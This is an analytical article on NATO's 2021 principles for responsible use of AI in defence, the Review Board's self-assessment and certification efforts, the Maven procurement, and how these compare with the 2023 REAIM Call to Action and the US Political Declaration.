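# NATO's principles of responsible use of AI and their relation to the REAIM summits

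## The 2021 strategy and its six principles

The NATO Principles of Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence are six commitments that the members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) adopted in October 2021. They cover lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. NATO had no agreed policy on military AI before then, as its former legal adviser Hill wrote in 2020 in *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation*. Other international texts on the subject followed in 2023, including the Call to Action of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) and a US-drafted Political Declaration.

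NATO is a military alliance of 32 states (30 in 2021) in Europe and North America, known as allies. It decides by consensus, so a text passes only if no government objects. The allies own most of the forces, buy most of the equipment and write their own rules for using it, so NATO cannot impose an AI policy on a national army. The strategy the allies adopted in 2021 is a political commitment. A government that ignores it may face criticism from the others, but no court will enforce it. The strategy does not change existing legal duties, including those under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict.

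### The strategy and its aims

The principles are part of NATO's first AI strategy, which defence ministers agreed to on 21 October 2021 (NATO, 2021). The full strategy is not public, as *NATO Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Kaushik, 2021) pointed out, and outsiders have only a summary. Publishing even a summary was unusual for NATO. David van Weel, then the NATO official in charge of emerging security challenges, said at a webinar in December 2021 that the alliance was "not known" for publishing a lot. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he hoped publication would help overcome distrust of military AI.

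In the summary, NATO lists four aims. The allies want to lead by example in developing and using AI responsibly, to speed up its adoption and make their systems work together (interoperability), to protect their own AI technology and ability to innovate, and to guard against malicious use of AI by states and other groups. NATO places putting the principles into practice under the third aim, an early sign that it regarded responsible use as a security matter as well as an ethical one.

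Faster adoption was thus a goal from the start. The deputy head of NATO's innovation unit had already described adoption and responsible use as complementary in an article (NATO, 2020). The argument was that a principle like governability implies a technical feature, such as a way to switch a system off, and what engineers learn from designing and testing that feature makes the principle more precise. This is convincing when a safeguard also improves the product, as testing usually does, but less so when it causes delay, as when a second human check slows the response to an attack. The summary contains no rule for such cases. Van Weel thought governments should regulate military AI, but not so tightly that they could no longer defend themselves against, for example, a swarm of AI-guided drones.

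### What each principle requires

The principles apply to every type of AI application, from payroll software to the control of unmanned vehicles, and to every stage of a system's life cycle, from design through testing and use to updates and retirement. Kaushik noted that the summary does not mention lethal autonomous weapons. States were already discussing those at the United Nations in Geneva, and Hill thought allies might hesitate to repeat the debate in Brussels.

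**Lawfulness.** Allies commit to developing and using AI in accordance with their own laws and international law, including humanitarian law and human rights law, "as applicable". Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, describes the closing phrase as a hedge on human rights law. The phrase also fits NATO's practice, cited by Hill, of expecting each state to act within its own legal framework without demanding one common body of law. Two allies could therefore reach different legal conclusions about the same tool. In Liivoja's view, lawfulness is listed separately because obeying the law is necessary but not sufficient for responsible use.

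**Responsibility and accountability.** Developers and users must apply "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and humans must be clearly responsible for the outcome. Liivoja reads this as covering both how closely people must be involved while a system is being built and operated and who answers for the consequences. The wording on consequences is firm, since human responsibility "shall apply", although the procedures for holding anyone to account remain national. The level of involvement required depends on what counts as "appropriate". International humanitarian law requires a high level of control over force but does not fix how much a human must intervene. Liivoja suspects that no more exact rule could hold for all systems, because the right degree of involvement varies with the system and its surroundings.

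**Explainability and traceability.** AI applications must be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and reviewers at NATO or national level must be able to verify and validate them. Most of this work happens during development and testing, when engineers create the records that reviewers will later need. The principle does not specify who must understand the system, though an engineer, an analyst and a commander would each need a different explanation. The law also offers only partial guidance. Liivoja observes that it does not require soldiers to know the physics of a projectile, but that nobody can take proper care to spare civilians without knowing what a system can and cannot do.

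**Reliability** is the most concrete of the six principles. Every application needs an explicit and well-defined use case, and allies must test its safety, security and robustness within that use case throughout its life cycle, using NATO or national certification procedures where these exist. The text does not qualify these requirements with the word "appropriate", but allies have not agreed what error rate is acceptable.

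**Governability** concerns systems that behave in ways nobody intended. Designers must allow for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and for the detection of unintended consequences, and operators must be able to step in, for instance by disengaging the system or turning it off. The principle covers more than the law does. In Liivoja's example, an AI system that tends to cause friendly fire would not break any rule of armed conflict, but it would clearly be a governability problem.

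**Bias mitigation.** Allies will take "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias in development, in use and in data sets. A NATO staff paper on gender perspectives places the first design decisions about bias before initial development. The words "minimise" and "unintended" limit the commitment. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that US officials chose the same two words for a very similar clause because bias cannot be completely eliminated and some bias is deliberate. For example, an army may want its promotion software to favour people with language skills.

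### The American model and what NATO changed

Five of the six principles can be traced to the US Department of Defense. The Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advises the department, recommended five ethical principles for AI in 2019 after 15 months of consultation, and the department adopted them in February 2020. Allies had some part in this process. *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) reports that officials from close partner nations joined the monthly meetings of the working group behind the recommendations. The table compares NATO's list with the wording in the department's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*.

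| US principle (2020) | NATO principle (2021) | Main differences in NATO's wording |
|---|---|---|
| No separate entry | Lawfulness | New; names international humanitarian law and human rights law |
| Responsible | Responsibility and accountability | Keeps "appropriate levels of judgment and care"; adds accountability |
| Traceable | Explainability and traceability | Adds explainability; omits the US reference to "relevant personnel" and to design documentation |
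| Reliable | Reliability | Replaces "effectiveness" with "robustness"; adds certification |
| Governable | Governability | Adds human-machine interaction; treats deactivation as one possible response |
| Equitable | Bias mitigation | Drops the word "equitable"; extends the duty to data sets |

NATO's version is broader in some places and looser in others. The US department committed to building in the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, while NATO requires the ability to "take steps", such as deactivation. The US text also requires relevant personnel to understand the technology, the development process and the methods of operation, which is easier to check than NATO's "appropriately understandable". Some detail probably had to be lost for 30 governments to accept the text.

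The largest addition is lawfulness. Stanley-Lockman treats law as implicit in all five US principles, so the addition changes the emphasis more than the substance. But it matches what other allies had been saying. France's 2019 strategy for military AI rested on three principles, which Hill lists as respect for international law, sufficient human control and the responsibility of human command. The guiding principles that a UN expert group drew up in 2018 and 2019, with allies taking part, also affirm that international humanitarian law continues to apply in full. They refer to human-machine interaction too, the phrase that NATO added under governability.

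Other French ideas have counterparts in the NATO text. The French ministry wanted to dispel any "black-box" effect, planned to require more critical systems to be more explainable, and called for certification schemes. Canada's defence data strategy included managing data throughout its life cycle to eliminate bias. Britain was still preparing its defence AI strategy, while Germany and the Netherlands had published little on the ethics of military AI beyond weapons and general risks. NATO credits "Allied approaches" and work in international forums but names no country, so these links are inferences from similar content.

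### An example: software that flags vehicles

Fortune's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) illustrated the US principles with systems that scan aerial imagery for targets. A simple version of such a tool shows what the NATO Principles mean in practice. Developers train a program on thousands of images in which people have marked the vehicles. The program learns the visual patterns of vehicles, then draws a box around each likely vehicle in a new image and gives it a confidence score. An analyst checks the boxes, discards the mistakes and writes a report.

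For reliability, the developers first define a use case, such as finding trucks and armoured vehicles in daylight satellite images of open country. They then choose training data to mitigate bias, because if nearly all the images come from one region, the program may mistake ordinary farm trucks elsewhere for military ones. They may also deliberately set the program to raise too many flags, since the analyst can delete a false one but will never see a vehicle that the program missed. The bias mitigation principle does not forbid this intended bias.

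For explainability and traceability, the developers record where the images came from, how people labelled them and which version of the program is in use. The analyst needs to know what a score of 70%, for example, means and when to distrust it. Stanley-Lockman describes an Australian tool for identifying protected sites, such as battlefield hospitals, that warns users when its confidence in a classification is lower. Testers measure the program's error rate under the conditions in the use case, and also try camouflage and decoys, since NATO expects adversaries to exploit weaknesses in allied AI. If a unit later wants to use the program on snow-covered ground or on drone video, that falls outside the use case and the testing has to start again.

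Once the tool is in service, the principle of responsibility and accountability requires identifiable people to answer for approving it, for the analyst's report and for any decision that follows. Lawfulness matters most if that decision is an attack. The commander still has to verify that a vehicle marked by the tool is a lawful target and weigh the likely harm to civilians. Governability matters when something goes wrong. If false detections increase after a software update, someone must notice, and the unit must be able to turn the tool off and go back to searching by eye.

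### Too vague to constrain anyone?

The example also shows the main weakness of the principles. One ally could release the tool with an error rate that another would reject, and both could claim to have complied. Kaushik complained soon after publication that phrases such as "appropriate levels" and "appropriately understandable" needed explanation. Liivoja, writing three and a half years later, still found that such wording raises as many questions as it answers. Hill had anticipated this problem in 2020, noting that national strategies used much the same vocabulary but that it was unclear whether governments would agree on how to apply it to a specific military use.

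Defenders reply that the principles serve a more modest purpose. NATO calls them a "baseline" for allies and says they should provide the coherence needed for interoperability. Stanley-Lockman explains that coalition forces may be unable to operate together if the partners believe that each other's systems rest on different legal and ethical assumptions. Smaller allies may also prefer to wait for an alliance position before spending resources on their own. The word "appropriate" may still have substance, too. Steene and Jenks, commenting on the US declaration, read it as a sliding scale on which testing and safeguards become stricter as the potential harm from a failure rises.

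The reply explains why allies wanted a common list, but it does not fully answer the objection, because a baseline helps forces work together only if they interpret it in roughly the same way. That common interpretation was still missing in 2026. In May of that year Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, described a hypothetical case in which two allies analyse imagery with their own national AI models and send a commander contradictory reports, leaving the commander unsure which to trust. Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026) reported that Lynch called for agreed standards on how allies train and document their models and on what level of confidence is good enough for operations. Van Weel had acknowledged in 2021 that principles "need to be verifiable", and had proposed test centres where allies could check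 their systems against common protocols. In 2022 NATO also created a Review Board to help turn the six principles into working procedures.

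## The Review Board and the attempt to turn principles into procedure, from 2022

In October 2022, a year after adopting the NATO Principles, defence ministers agreed to set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board. Each ally nominates one member, who can come from government, academia, the private sector or civil society, and from fields ranging from computer science to philosophy. When the board met on 7 February 2023, NATO (2023) said its members included lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethics experts. Finland and Sweden, which were still waiting to join the alliance, also took part.

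### Functions and powers

The founding text gives the board three functions. The board writes toolkits for responsible AI, including a certification standard. It guides how the NATO Enterprise, meaning NATO's own commands, agencies and staff, applies the principles. It also supports the allies, mainly by sharing what it learns from this work. Its functions do not include approving or stopping systems, so despite its name the board is closer to a standards committee than to a regulator.

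Nearly all the obligations fall on the NATO Enterprise.

| Instrument | NATO Enterprise | Allies' own forces |
|---|---|---|
| NATO Principles | Political commitment | Political commitment |
| Self-assessment | Project owners complete one periodically | No requirement |
| Certification standard | Must comply once NATO issues it | Voluntary |
| Toolkits | Main intended user | Available to allies that want them |

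If a NATO agency builds software that flags vehicles in satellite images, the project owner must periodically assess it against the six principles. NATO does not require this assessment when a national army builds the same program. Because the allies own most of the alliance's forces, most of its military AI probably falls outside the requirement. National armies are still bound by the law and covered by their governments' political commitment to the principles, which some governments have repeated at home. The Dutch government, for example, has told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of its parliament, that it supports the NATO Principles.

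NATO also instructed the board not to raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. This makes sense for paperwork that catches no problems, but NATO did not define which barriers are necessary, so a project manager with a deadline could call almost any slow check unnecessary.

### How a self-assessment can work

The board's assessment forms do not appear to be public. *Applying Responsible AI into Military AI Products and Services* (Street and Bjelogrlic, 2024) describes a method that gives some idea of what such an assessment involves. Street and Bjelogrlic wrote in a personal capacity, drawing on work at the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys and runs much of NATO's technology.

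In their method, the team first assesses risk by asking what happens if the AI is wrong and how much the organisation depends on it. The team considers nine kinds of risk, including operational failure, security holes, legal breaches, physical harm and damage to the organisation's reputation, and then places the system in a risk tier. A tool that gathers open-source information for a human reader would presumably be in a low tier, and one that activates a missile defence in a high tier. The tier helps the team decide whether each check on a list is required, recommended or unnecessary. The checks cover the data, the model, explainability, fairness, integration with other systems, the team's way of working and the audit trail. For the vehicle software, a data check might test whether the images come from enough regions, and a model check whether errors become more frequent in certain terrain.

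The development team decides case by case which steps are necessary, and it may skip even a required check that is irrelevant or unfeasible if it records why. Colleagues from the same team can act as reviewers, and independent reviewers are used mostly for higher tiers. Street and Bjelogrlic justify this flexibility by pointing out that applications, models and data sets vary too much for one detailed list to suit them all. They also warn that a team can follow the process and still miss problems. The risk rating seems the weakest point, because a team that sets it too low also avoids the checks and outside review that might have revealed the mistake.

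### The missing certification standard

At its February 2023 meeting, the board began writing a certification standard for responsible AI, which NATO expected by the end of that year. The standard was meant to turn the principles into concrete checks, notably on governability, traceability and reliability. NATO wanted it to help companies and public institutions ensure that new AI and data projects complied with international law and the alliance's values.

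NATO had specified a process standard, which sets out the steps a project must take, not the performance a system must reach. Such a standard could require the developers of the vehicle software to test it on images from every region in its use case and record the results, but it would not determine whether missing one truck in ten is acceptable. The choice is understandable, because an error rate tolerable in a logistics tool could be dangerous in a targeting tool, but it means that two certified systems could perform very differently.

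There appears to be no public record that NATO completed or issued the standard. Five months after the deadline, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, by the NATO adviser Nguyen (2024), listed the alliance's milestones on new technologies but did not include the standard. In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO still listed "a growing range of standards" and assessment templates among the outcomes it wanted. The long timeline on NATO's web page *Innovation and technology* (2026), updated on 30 November 2026, includes the start of work on the standard and events as minor as the launch of a web portal in March 2026, but no completed standard. The page still describes the board as the focal point for governing responsible AI.

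NATO may have issued the standard internally, but companies cannot design products to meet a standard they cannot read, and outsiders cannot tell whether the duty to comply "once issued" has taken effect.

### A toolkit based on the Pentagon's

The work produced at least one practical tool. In October 2024 Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's director of responsible AI, said his team had developed a version of its toolkit with NATO. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies*, the developers started from the American version and mapped it to the NATO Principles and to NATO's approach to data and the AI life cycle. Johnson told the outlet that the NATO version was not publicly available.

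The American original, which the Pentagon put online in November 2023, gives some idea of the contents. The *Responsible AI Toolkit*, from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), is an interactive checklist. Users go to the current stage of their project and find questions to consider, along with tools that help answer them. Teams should deal with questions labeled "gate" before moving to the next stage, and a team that joins halfway can go back and check for missed gates. CDAO's *AI Assurance (AIA) Toolkit*, the apparent successor, is also a self-evaluation resource.

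Johnson hoped that aligned procedures would eventually spare allies from repeating each other's tests. If one country had certified a model through a process similar to the American one, the United States might not have to certify it again. That would save time and make it easier to connect national systems in a joint operation.

Besides the certificate, however, the second country would need to see the test records and confirm that its intended use matched the tested one. A shared toolkit can make the records easier to compare, but allies would still have to agree on acceptable error rates.

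Allies also need confidence that they all still want the same safeguards. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), published by the Estonian think tank ICDS, says Europeans had assumed that AI-enabled weapons from the United States would continue to comply with the shared principles. It argues that American policy has since abandoned many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy and now prioritises speed. If that is right, European buyers have a stronger reason to repeat the tests themselves.

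### Autonomous systems and start-ups

Ministers approved NATO's Autonomy Implementation Plan in the same month as the Review Board. The plan's public summary applies the six principles to AI-enabled autonomous systems and gives the board a part in putting them into practice. It also aligns NATO with the 2019 UN guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons. The summary presents "clear pathways" to responsible use as a goal but does not lay them out. A drone developer can learn from it that the principle of governability applies, but not, for instance, how quickly an operator must be able to take back control.

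The NATO Innovation Fund has a more developed procedure. Twenty-four allies finance this €1 billion venture capital fund, which backs start-ups whose technology has civilian and military uses. The NATO Innovation Fund's *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy* (2026) sets out five criteria for judging responsible use:

- strategic alignment, including commercial prospects
- the technology's potential to solve critical defence problems
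- the company's leadership and governance
- possible harm to others, and ways to reduce it
- conformity with NATO's principles and international law

After investing, the fund reviews responsible use every year and draws up an action plan with the company. It also applies the six AI principles to autonomous systems. For biotechnology and human enhancement, it uses a separate list of NATO principles, which includes informed consent.

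The principles can affect investment here, since the fund can decline to invest. This also suits one of NATO's motives for having them. *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2026) explains that the alliance had struggled to establish credibility with private firms and wanted to present itself as ethical and trustworthy. However, the fund's policy does not set a minimum score or specify how much a poor result on the principles would count against a promising product.

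### The purchase of Maven

In March 2025 NCIA bought the Maven Smart System NATO from the American software company Palantir for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. Maven combines data from many sources and uses AI to help headquarters staff with intelligence, planning and targeting. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) noted that American commands around the world already relied on it to share and analyse planning data. NCIA and Allied Command Operations both belong to the NATO Enterprise, so Maven should fall under the self-assessment requirement.

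The purchase was unusually quick, taking six months from outlining the requirement to acquiring the system, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* reported that allies had agreed to buy the system without competing bids and that nine NATO nations were already using Maven. NCIA announced that staff would be able to use AI "safely and securely", but it did not mention the NATO Principles, the Review Board or any self-assessment.

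Later announcements did not fill this gap. According to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), the system met all of the command's requirements in June 2026, after a year of testing that included several exercises. NATO's Security Accreditation Board also cleared it for the alliance's classified network. Security accreditation covers the protection of information, not how often a model misidentifies a target or whether an officer can understand its output, and the announcement gives no test results on either point.

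A single assessment at the time of purchase is not enough for Maven. The reliability principle requires a well-defined use case, but Maven is a platform that can run different AI models, including ones from the French company Mistral AI and the American company Meta, and staff build their own applications on it. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) reported just under 50 new applications. Colonel Arnel David, the programme's director, expected hundreds of people to be building software on it by the end of the year. He also spoke of connecting a "multinational sensor-shooter kill chain", which means linking the sensors that find targets to the weapons that strike them. An application that schedules transport and one that ranks targets would need separate use cases and risk ratings, and replacing the model in either would require new tests. The project's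 owners may be doing all this privately, but NATO does not appear to have disclosed any assessment of Maven against the principles.

### Can secret self-assessments build trust?

Critics can fairly object that outsiders cannot check a self-assessment whose results stay secret. The people who complete it usually want their project to go ahead, and few other bodies could catch their mistakes. *Einsatz von KI-gestützten Zielsystemen im militärischen Kontext und völkerrechtliche Implikationen* (2026), a German government reply to parliament, confirmed that neither the UN nor the EU has a mechanism for a final check of military AI systems against international humanitarian law. States that have ratified the relevant treaty must review new weapons themselves.

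Still, there are good reasons for NATO's design. Developers know their systems best and can find problems early, and light procedures suit NATO's wish for speed. Because use is voluntary, governments do not have to open their national systems to one another, which probably made it easier for all of them to agree. Secrecy also has a military purpose, since a published list of a targeting system's failures would show an adversary which camouflage to use. The board still shares information from its work with the allies, so a government that doubts an assessment has a place to raise it.

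These are reasons to keep detailed results classified, but not to withhold the blank forms or refuse to confirm that a particular system has been assessed. The Pentagon made its own toolkit public from the start. The UK Ministry of Defence published *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), an overview of its work on responsible AI, as part of a commitment to transparency.

The closest comparison with Maven comes from the Netherlands, whose forces also use Palantir software. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026), a letter to parliament, sets out three safeguards. Only screened Palantir employees with Dutch nationality may access the network, all data stay in the ministry's own private cloud, and Palantir staff take no part in operations or exercises and see only metadata. The ministry plans to phase out the software once a European system is ready, which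 it expects in mid-2028. The safeguards concern control of data and do not cover accuracy or bias, but the ministry published them without having to reveal any weakness in the software. NATO listed building trust, including with the public, as the Review Board's first aim, and could disclose at least as much about the conditions under which it uses Maven.

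## The Hague, 2023: how the Call to Action and the US declaration compare with NATO's principles

On 15 and 16 February 2023, eight days after the Review Board's meeting, delegations from 80 countries gathered in The Hague for the first REAIM summit. The Netherlands organised it, with South Korea as co-host. About 2,000 people attended, including academics, campaigners and company representatives. The organisers did not invite Russia, which had invaded Ukraine the year before.

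Before the summit, governments had discussed military AI together mainly in the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. The summit covered a much wider range of uses and, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, took the idea of "responsible AI" beyond the United States and NATO. On the second day, after a closed meeting of governments, the Dutch foreign minister announced the Call to Action. The United States launched its Political Declaration the same day, and neither text refers to the other.

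The Call to Action invites "all stakeholders worldwide" to join, including companies, universities and international organisations, while only states can endorse the Political Declaration. Neither creates legal obligations.

### Who endorsed them

Published counts of the governments supporting the Call to Action differ. Courthouse News reported 60 countries on the day, and *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post, reported more than 60. Dutch ministers gave the number as "almost 60" in April 2023, in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Hammelburg, Hoekstra and Ollongren, 2023), and as "more than 50" that June, in a letter published as the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023).

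The official list from the Government of the Netherlands (2023) has 57 entries, which fits both of the ministers' figures. The higher numbers come from reporters writing as the summit closed and were probably rounded or premature. One of the 57 is Palestine, which may be why the list's web page is titled *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories*. India, Brazil and South Africa attended the summit but did not endorse the text.

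The United States was at first the declaration's only public supporter. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, when a revised version was ready. Less than two weeks later, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) listed 46, including the United States. The total reached 54 by March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), and almost 60 by October, according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024). Ukraine, Israel and New Zealand were among the states that endorsed it later.

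China endorsed the Call to Action, but Wang noted in the South China Morning Post in November 2023 that it had not joined the US declaration. China had recommended working through the UN. The Call to Action also committed China to less than the declaration would have, as the comparison below shows.

All 32 of today's NATO allies endorsed at least one of the Call to Action and the US declaration in 2023, and 27 endorsed both. The Dutch list of countries endorsing the Call to Action includes 29 of them, all but Albania, Hungary and Iceland. Finland and Sweden are on the list but had not yet joined NATO, so it covers 27 of the 30 allies at the time. The State Department's November 2023 list for the declaration includes 30 of today's allies, all but Norway and Poland, and 29 of the 31 at that date. Either country could have endorsed it later. Poland's absence probably does not indicate opposition,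 since the country had co-sponsored an American proposal on autonomous weapons at the UN talks that May.

### The comparison, principle by principle

The table compares the six NATO Principles with the final version of the US declaration (the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan keeps a copy) and the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023). Letters refer to paragraphs of the declaration, and numbers to points in the Call to Action.

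| NATO principle | Political Declaration (November 2023) | Call to Action (February 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | B: steps such as legal reviews to keep use consistent with international law, in particular humanitarian law; human rights law not named | Preamble, 17: accordance with international law; neither humanitarian nor human rights law named |
| Responsibility and accountability | Preamble, C, E: a responsible human chain of command, oversight by senior officials, "appropriate care" by relevant personnel | 6, 12: humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions; human oversight, given people's limited time and capacity |
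| Explainability and traceability | F, G: methods, data sources and documentation that a state's own defence personnel can audit; trained users | 13: users should sufficiently understand the system; nothing on audits |
| Reliability | H, I: explicit, well-defined uses; testing within those uses across the whole life cycle | 7, 8: a need to assess risks; a warning about adoption without enough testing |
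| Governability | J: ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to respond, for example by deactivating a system | 12: "appropriate safeguards"; no deactivation clause |
| Bias mitigation | D: "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias | 10, 13: data quality controls; users should understand possible bias in data; no general duty to reduce bias |

The declaration is very close to NATO's text in four places. Both call for "proactive steps" to minimise "unintended" bias, although NATO also mentions data sets. Paragraph H requires "explicit, well-defined uses", where NATO requires explicit and well-defined use cases. Paragraph I, like NATO's text, requires states to test systems within those uses and throughout their life cycle, but it lists effectiveness where NATO lists robustness, and it omits certification. Paragraph J and NATO's governability principle both call for the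 ability to detect unintended consequences and respond to them, and both give deactivation as an example. NATO also calls for appropriate human-machine interaction, which has no direct equivalent in paragraph J.

The two texts also differ in how firmly they are worded. NATO's bias principle states that steps "will be taken", while the declaration lists measures that states "should" take. However, the declaration ends with a list of commitments, the first of which is that endorsing states "will" implement these measures, and this narrows the difference.

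Like NATO's principles, the Call to Action covers law, human responsibility and oversight. It is a different kind of document, though, in which seven of the 25 points begin with "We recognise" and four of the last nine begin with "We invite". Its clearest promise about the use of AI is in point 6, where endorsers undertake to "work to ensure" that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions. Point 19 invites states to develop national strategies and principles, which was hardly new for NATO allies, who had adopted common principles 16 months earlier.

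For the vehicle-detection software described earlier, a developer who followed the declaration would define where the software may be used, test it there, keep records that military auditors can read, and give the unit a way to respond when it behaves in unintended ways. These are most of the steps that the NATO Principles require. A developer with only the Call to Action would know that the analyst should understand the software's limits and that a human must answer for the result, but would not be told to define a use case or include an off switch.

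### What each text adds

Three of the declaration's measures go beyond NATO's wording. Paragraph C requires senior officials to oversee the development and deployment of "high-consequence applications", which include weapons. Steene and Jenks cite as an example a Pentagon directive that requires senior-level review of most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The declaration does not define "high-consequence", but the term would presumably cover a program that ranks targets and might not cover one that only counts trucks.

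Paragraph G of the US declaration requires training to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much and approve its recommendations without thinking. An analyst whose image-recognition software has been right for weeks may start to accept every object it marks. NATO's bias principle covers bias in the system and its data, not this human tendency.

The third addition, in paragraph I, concerns systems that keep learning or updating after delivery. States should check, for instance by monitoring, that critical safety features have not degraded. NATO's requirement to test throughout the life cycle could cover such systems too, but the declaration addresses them explicitly. If the vehicle software retrains itself on new images every month, the original test results apply only to an earlier version.

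Endorsing states also promise to "release appropriate information" about how they implement the measures, which is more openness than NATO's self-assessments offer. But each government decides what is appropriate, and because the promise comes from governments, it does not directly cover NATO agencies or their purchase of Maven. The audit clause also does not give allies a right to inspect each other's systems. Steene and Jenks explain that the clause is not meant to suggest that anyone outside a state's own defence establishment should be able to audit that state's systems.

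Most of what the Call to Action adds to NATO's principles concerns the wider effects of military AI. Its preamble lists unintended escalation among the worldwide concerns. This risk arises between opposing forces, and a project team cannot test for it on its own. Point 10 covers data from collection to deletion and calls for protection and quality controls from the early design phase. Point 15 calls for international exchange so that all states, "especially developing countries", can benefit from the technology and manage its risks. NATO, a military alliance of mostly wealthy countries, had less reason to raise that subject.

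Point 8 of the Call to Action deals with the same tension between speed and caution as NATO's instructions to the Review Board. Endorsers accept that adopting AI too slowly may put them at a military disadvantage and that adopting it before sufficient research and testing may cause inadvertent harm. The document gives both dangers equal weight, but the only remedy it offers is to exchange more lessons on reducing risk.

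### From twelve practices to ten measures

The declaration changed slightly between its launch by the United States in February and its endorsement by states in November. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the 12 practices in the first version. Ten of them remain in the November version as measures A to J. The twelfth, on continuing discussions between endorsing states, moved to the closing commitments without its sentence about applying the practices to exports of military AI.

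The other practice missing from the November text was a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons. The February text had called on states to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* led with this clause. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) urged Washington to seek agreement on the subject again but did not explain why the clause was removed, and Steene and Jenks do not discuss the removal in their paragraph-by-paragraph commentary. Austria and Ireland, which endorsed the November text, reject nuclear weapons and may have disliked a clause on how to use them, but this is a guess.

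The removal did not mean that US policy had changed. According to Fox News, State Department official Paul Dean later told reporters that the United States would never leave a decision on nuclear use to AI and had said so publicly with Britain and France. Those three are the only allies with their own nuclear weapons. *International Guidelines for Military AI* reports that the text of the 2024 REAIM summit again included human control of nuclear decisions.

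Most of the other edits made the text more flexible. Under the February version, states were to publish their principles and have senior officials oversee "all" high-consequence applications. The November version dropped "publish", "all" and a reference to "appropriate levels of human judgment", though the promise to release information partly makes up for the loss of "publish". But it added the clause on automation bias and a sentence asking states to consider using AI to better protect civilians.

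Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, had said at the summit that Washington would seek comments from other states. The looser wording may have been one of the concessions made to win their support.

### Influence or resemblance?

The declaration and the NATO Principles both derive from the Pentagon's 2020 principles, so their similarity does not prove that one came from the other. The best evidence of the declaration's sources is the commentary by Steene and Jenks, since Steene was a Pentagon official involved in developing the declaration. They state that paragraph D is "based on" the Pentagon's principle on equity. They call NATO's bias principle "very similar" but do not describe it as a source. They name no source for the paragraphs on defined uses, testing and deactivation.

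Outside accounts differ on how much credit NATO deserves. CNAS describes the February version as essentially restating principles from other US policy documents. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), published for the American Society of International Law, holds that the declaration internationalised both the Pentagon's and NATO's texts. That is a reasonable reading of the content, but it does not come from the declaration's drafters.

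The changes to the US declaration between February and November also hint at NATO's influence. The wording of the bias clause changed from "deliberate steps", the Pentagon's phrase, to "proactive steps", which is NATO's. Under the February clause on unintended behaviour, states were to build in the ability to disengage or deactivate a system, as in the Pentagon's principle. The November clause requires an ability to respond and mentions deactivation only as an example, as NATO did when it softened the same commitment in 2021. Steene and Jenks also credit "allies and partners" with contributing to the declaration.

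Judging from a few phrases, it seems likely that allies brought some of NATO's language into the second version, although only the Pentagon's influence is documented. However, the second version kept the Pentagon's "effectiveness" in paragraph I and dropped from paragraph E the reference to judgment, which NATO's principle still contains. American officials could also have made the changes that match NATO's wording on their own, to attract more states.

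There is even less evidence linking the Call to Action to NATO's principles. The Dutch ministers told parliament that it came out of about a year and a half of consultations with countries from all regions, as well as talks with companies, academics and civil society. NATO was among the organisations that shared their experience at the summit. Point 5 of the Call acknowledges existing "AI principles and international initiatives" without naming any. Ideas such as human responsibility were common in the debate by then, and nothing in the wording suggests that the drafters worked from NATO's list.

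### Critics of the two texts

The main complaint was that neither text would restrain anyone. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association warned in *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) that a state could endorse the US declaration, claim to follow it and then violate it "with impunity". Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told Courthouse News that the Call to Action had no means of enforcement and made it harder to see how states would reach a binding treaty.

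Campaigners also objected to how the two documents treat autonomous weapons. The Call to Action does not mention them. The declaration covers weapons and autonomous functions, but its general measures do not ban any weapon or set a specific limit on autonomy. An official of the Stop Killer Robots campaign called the declaration an attempt to undermine efforts towards a treaty.

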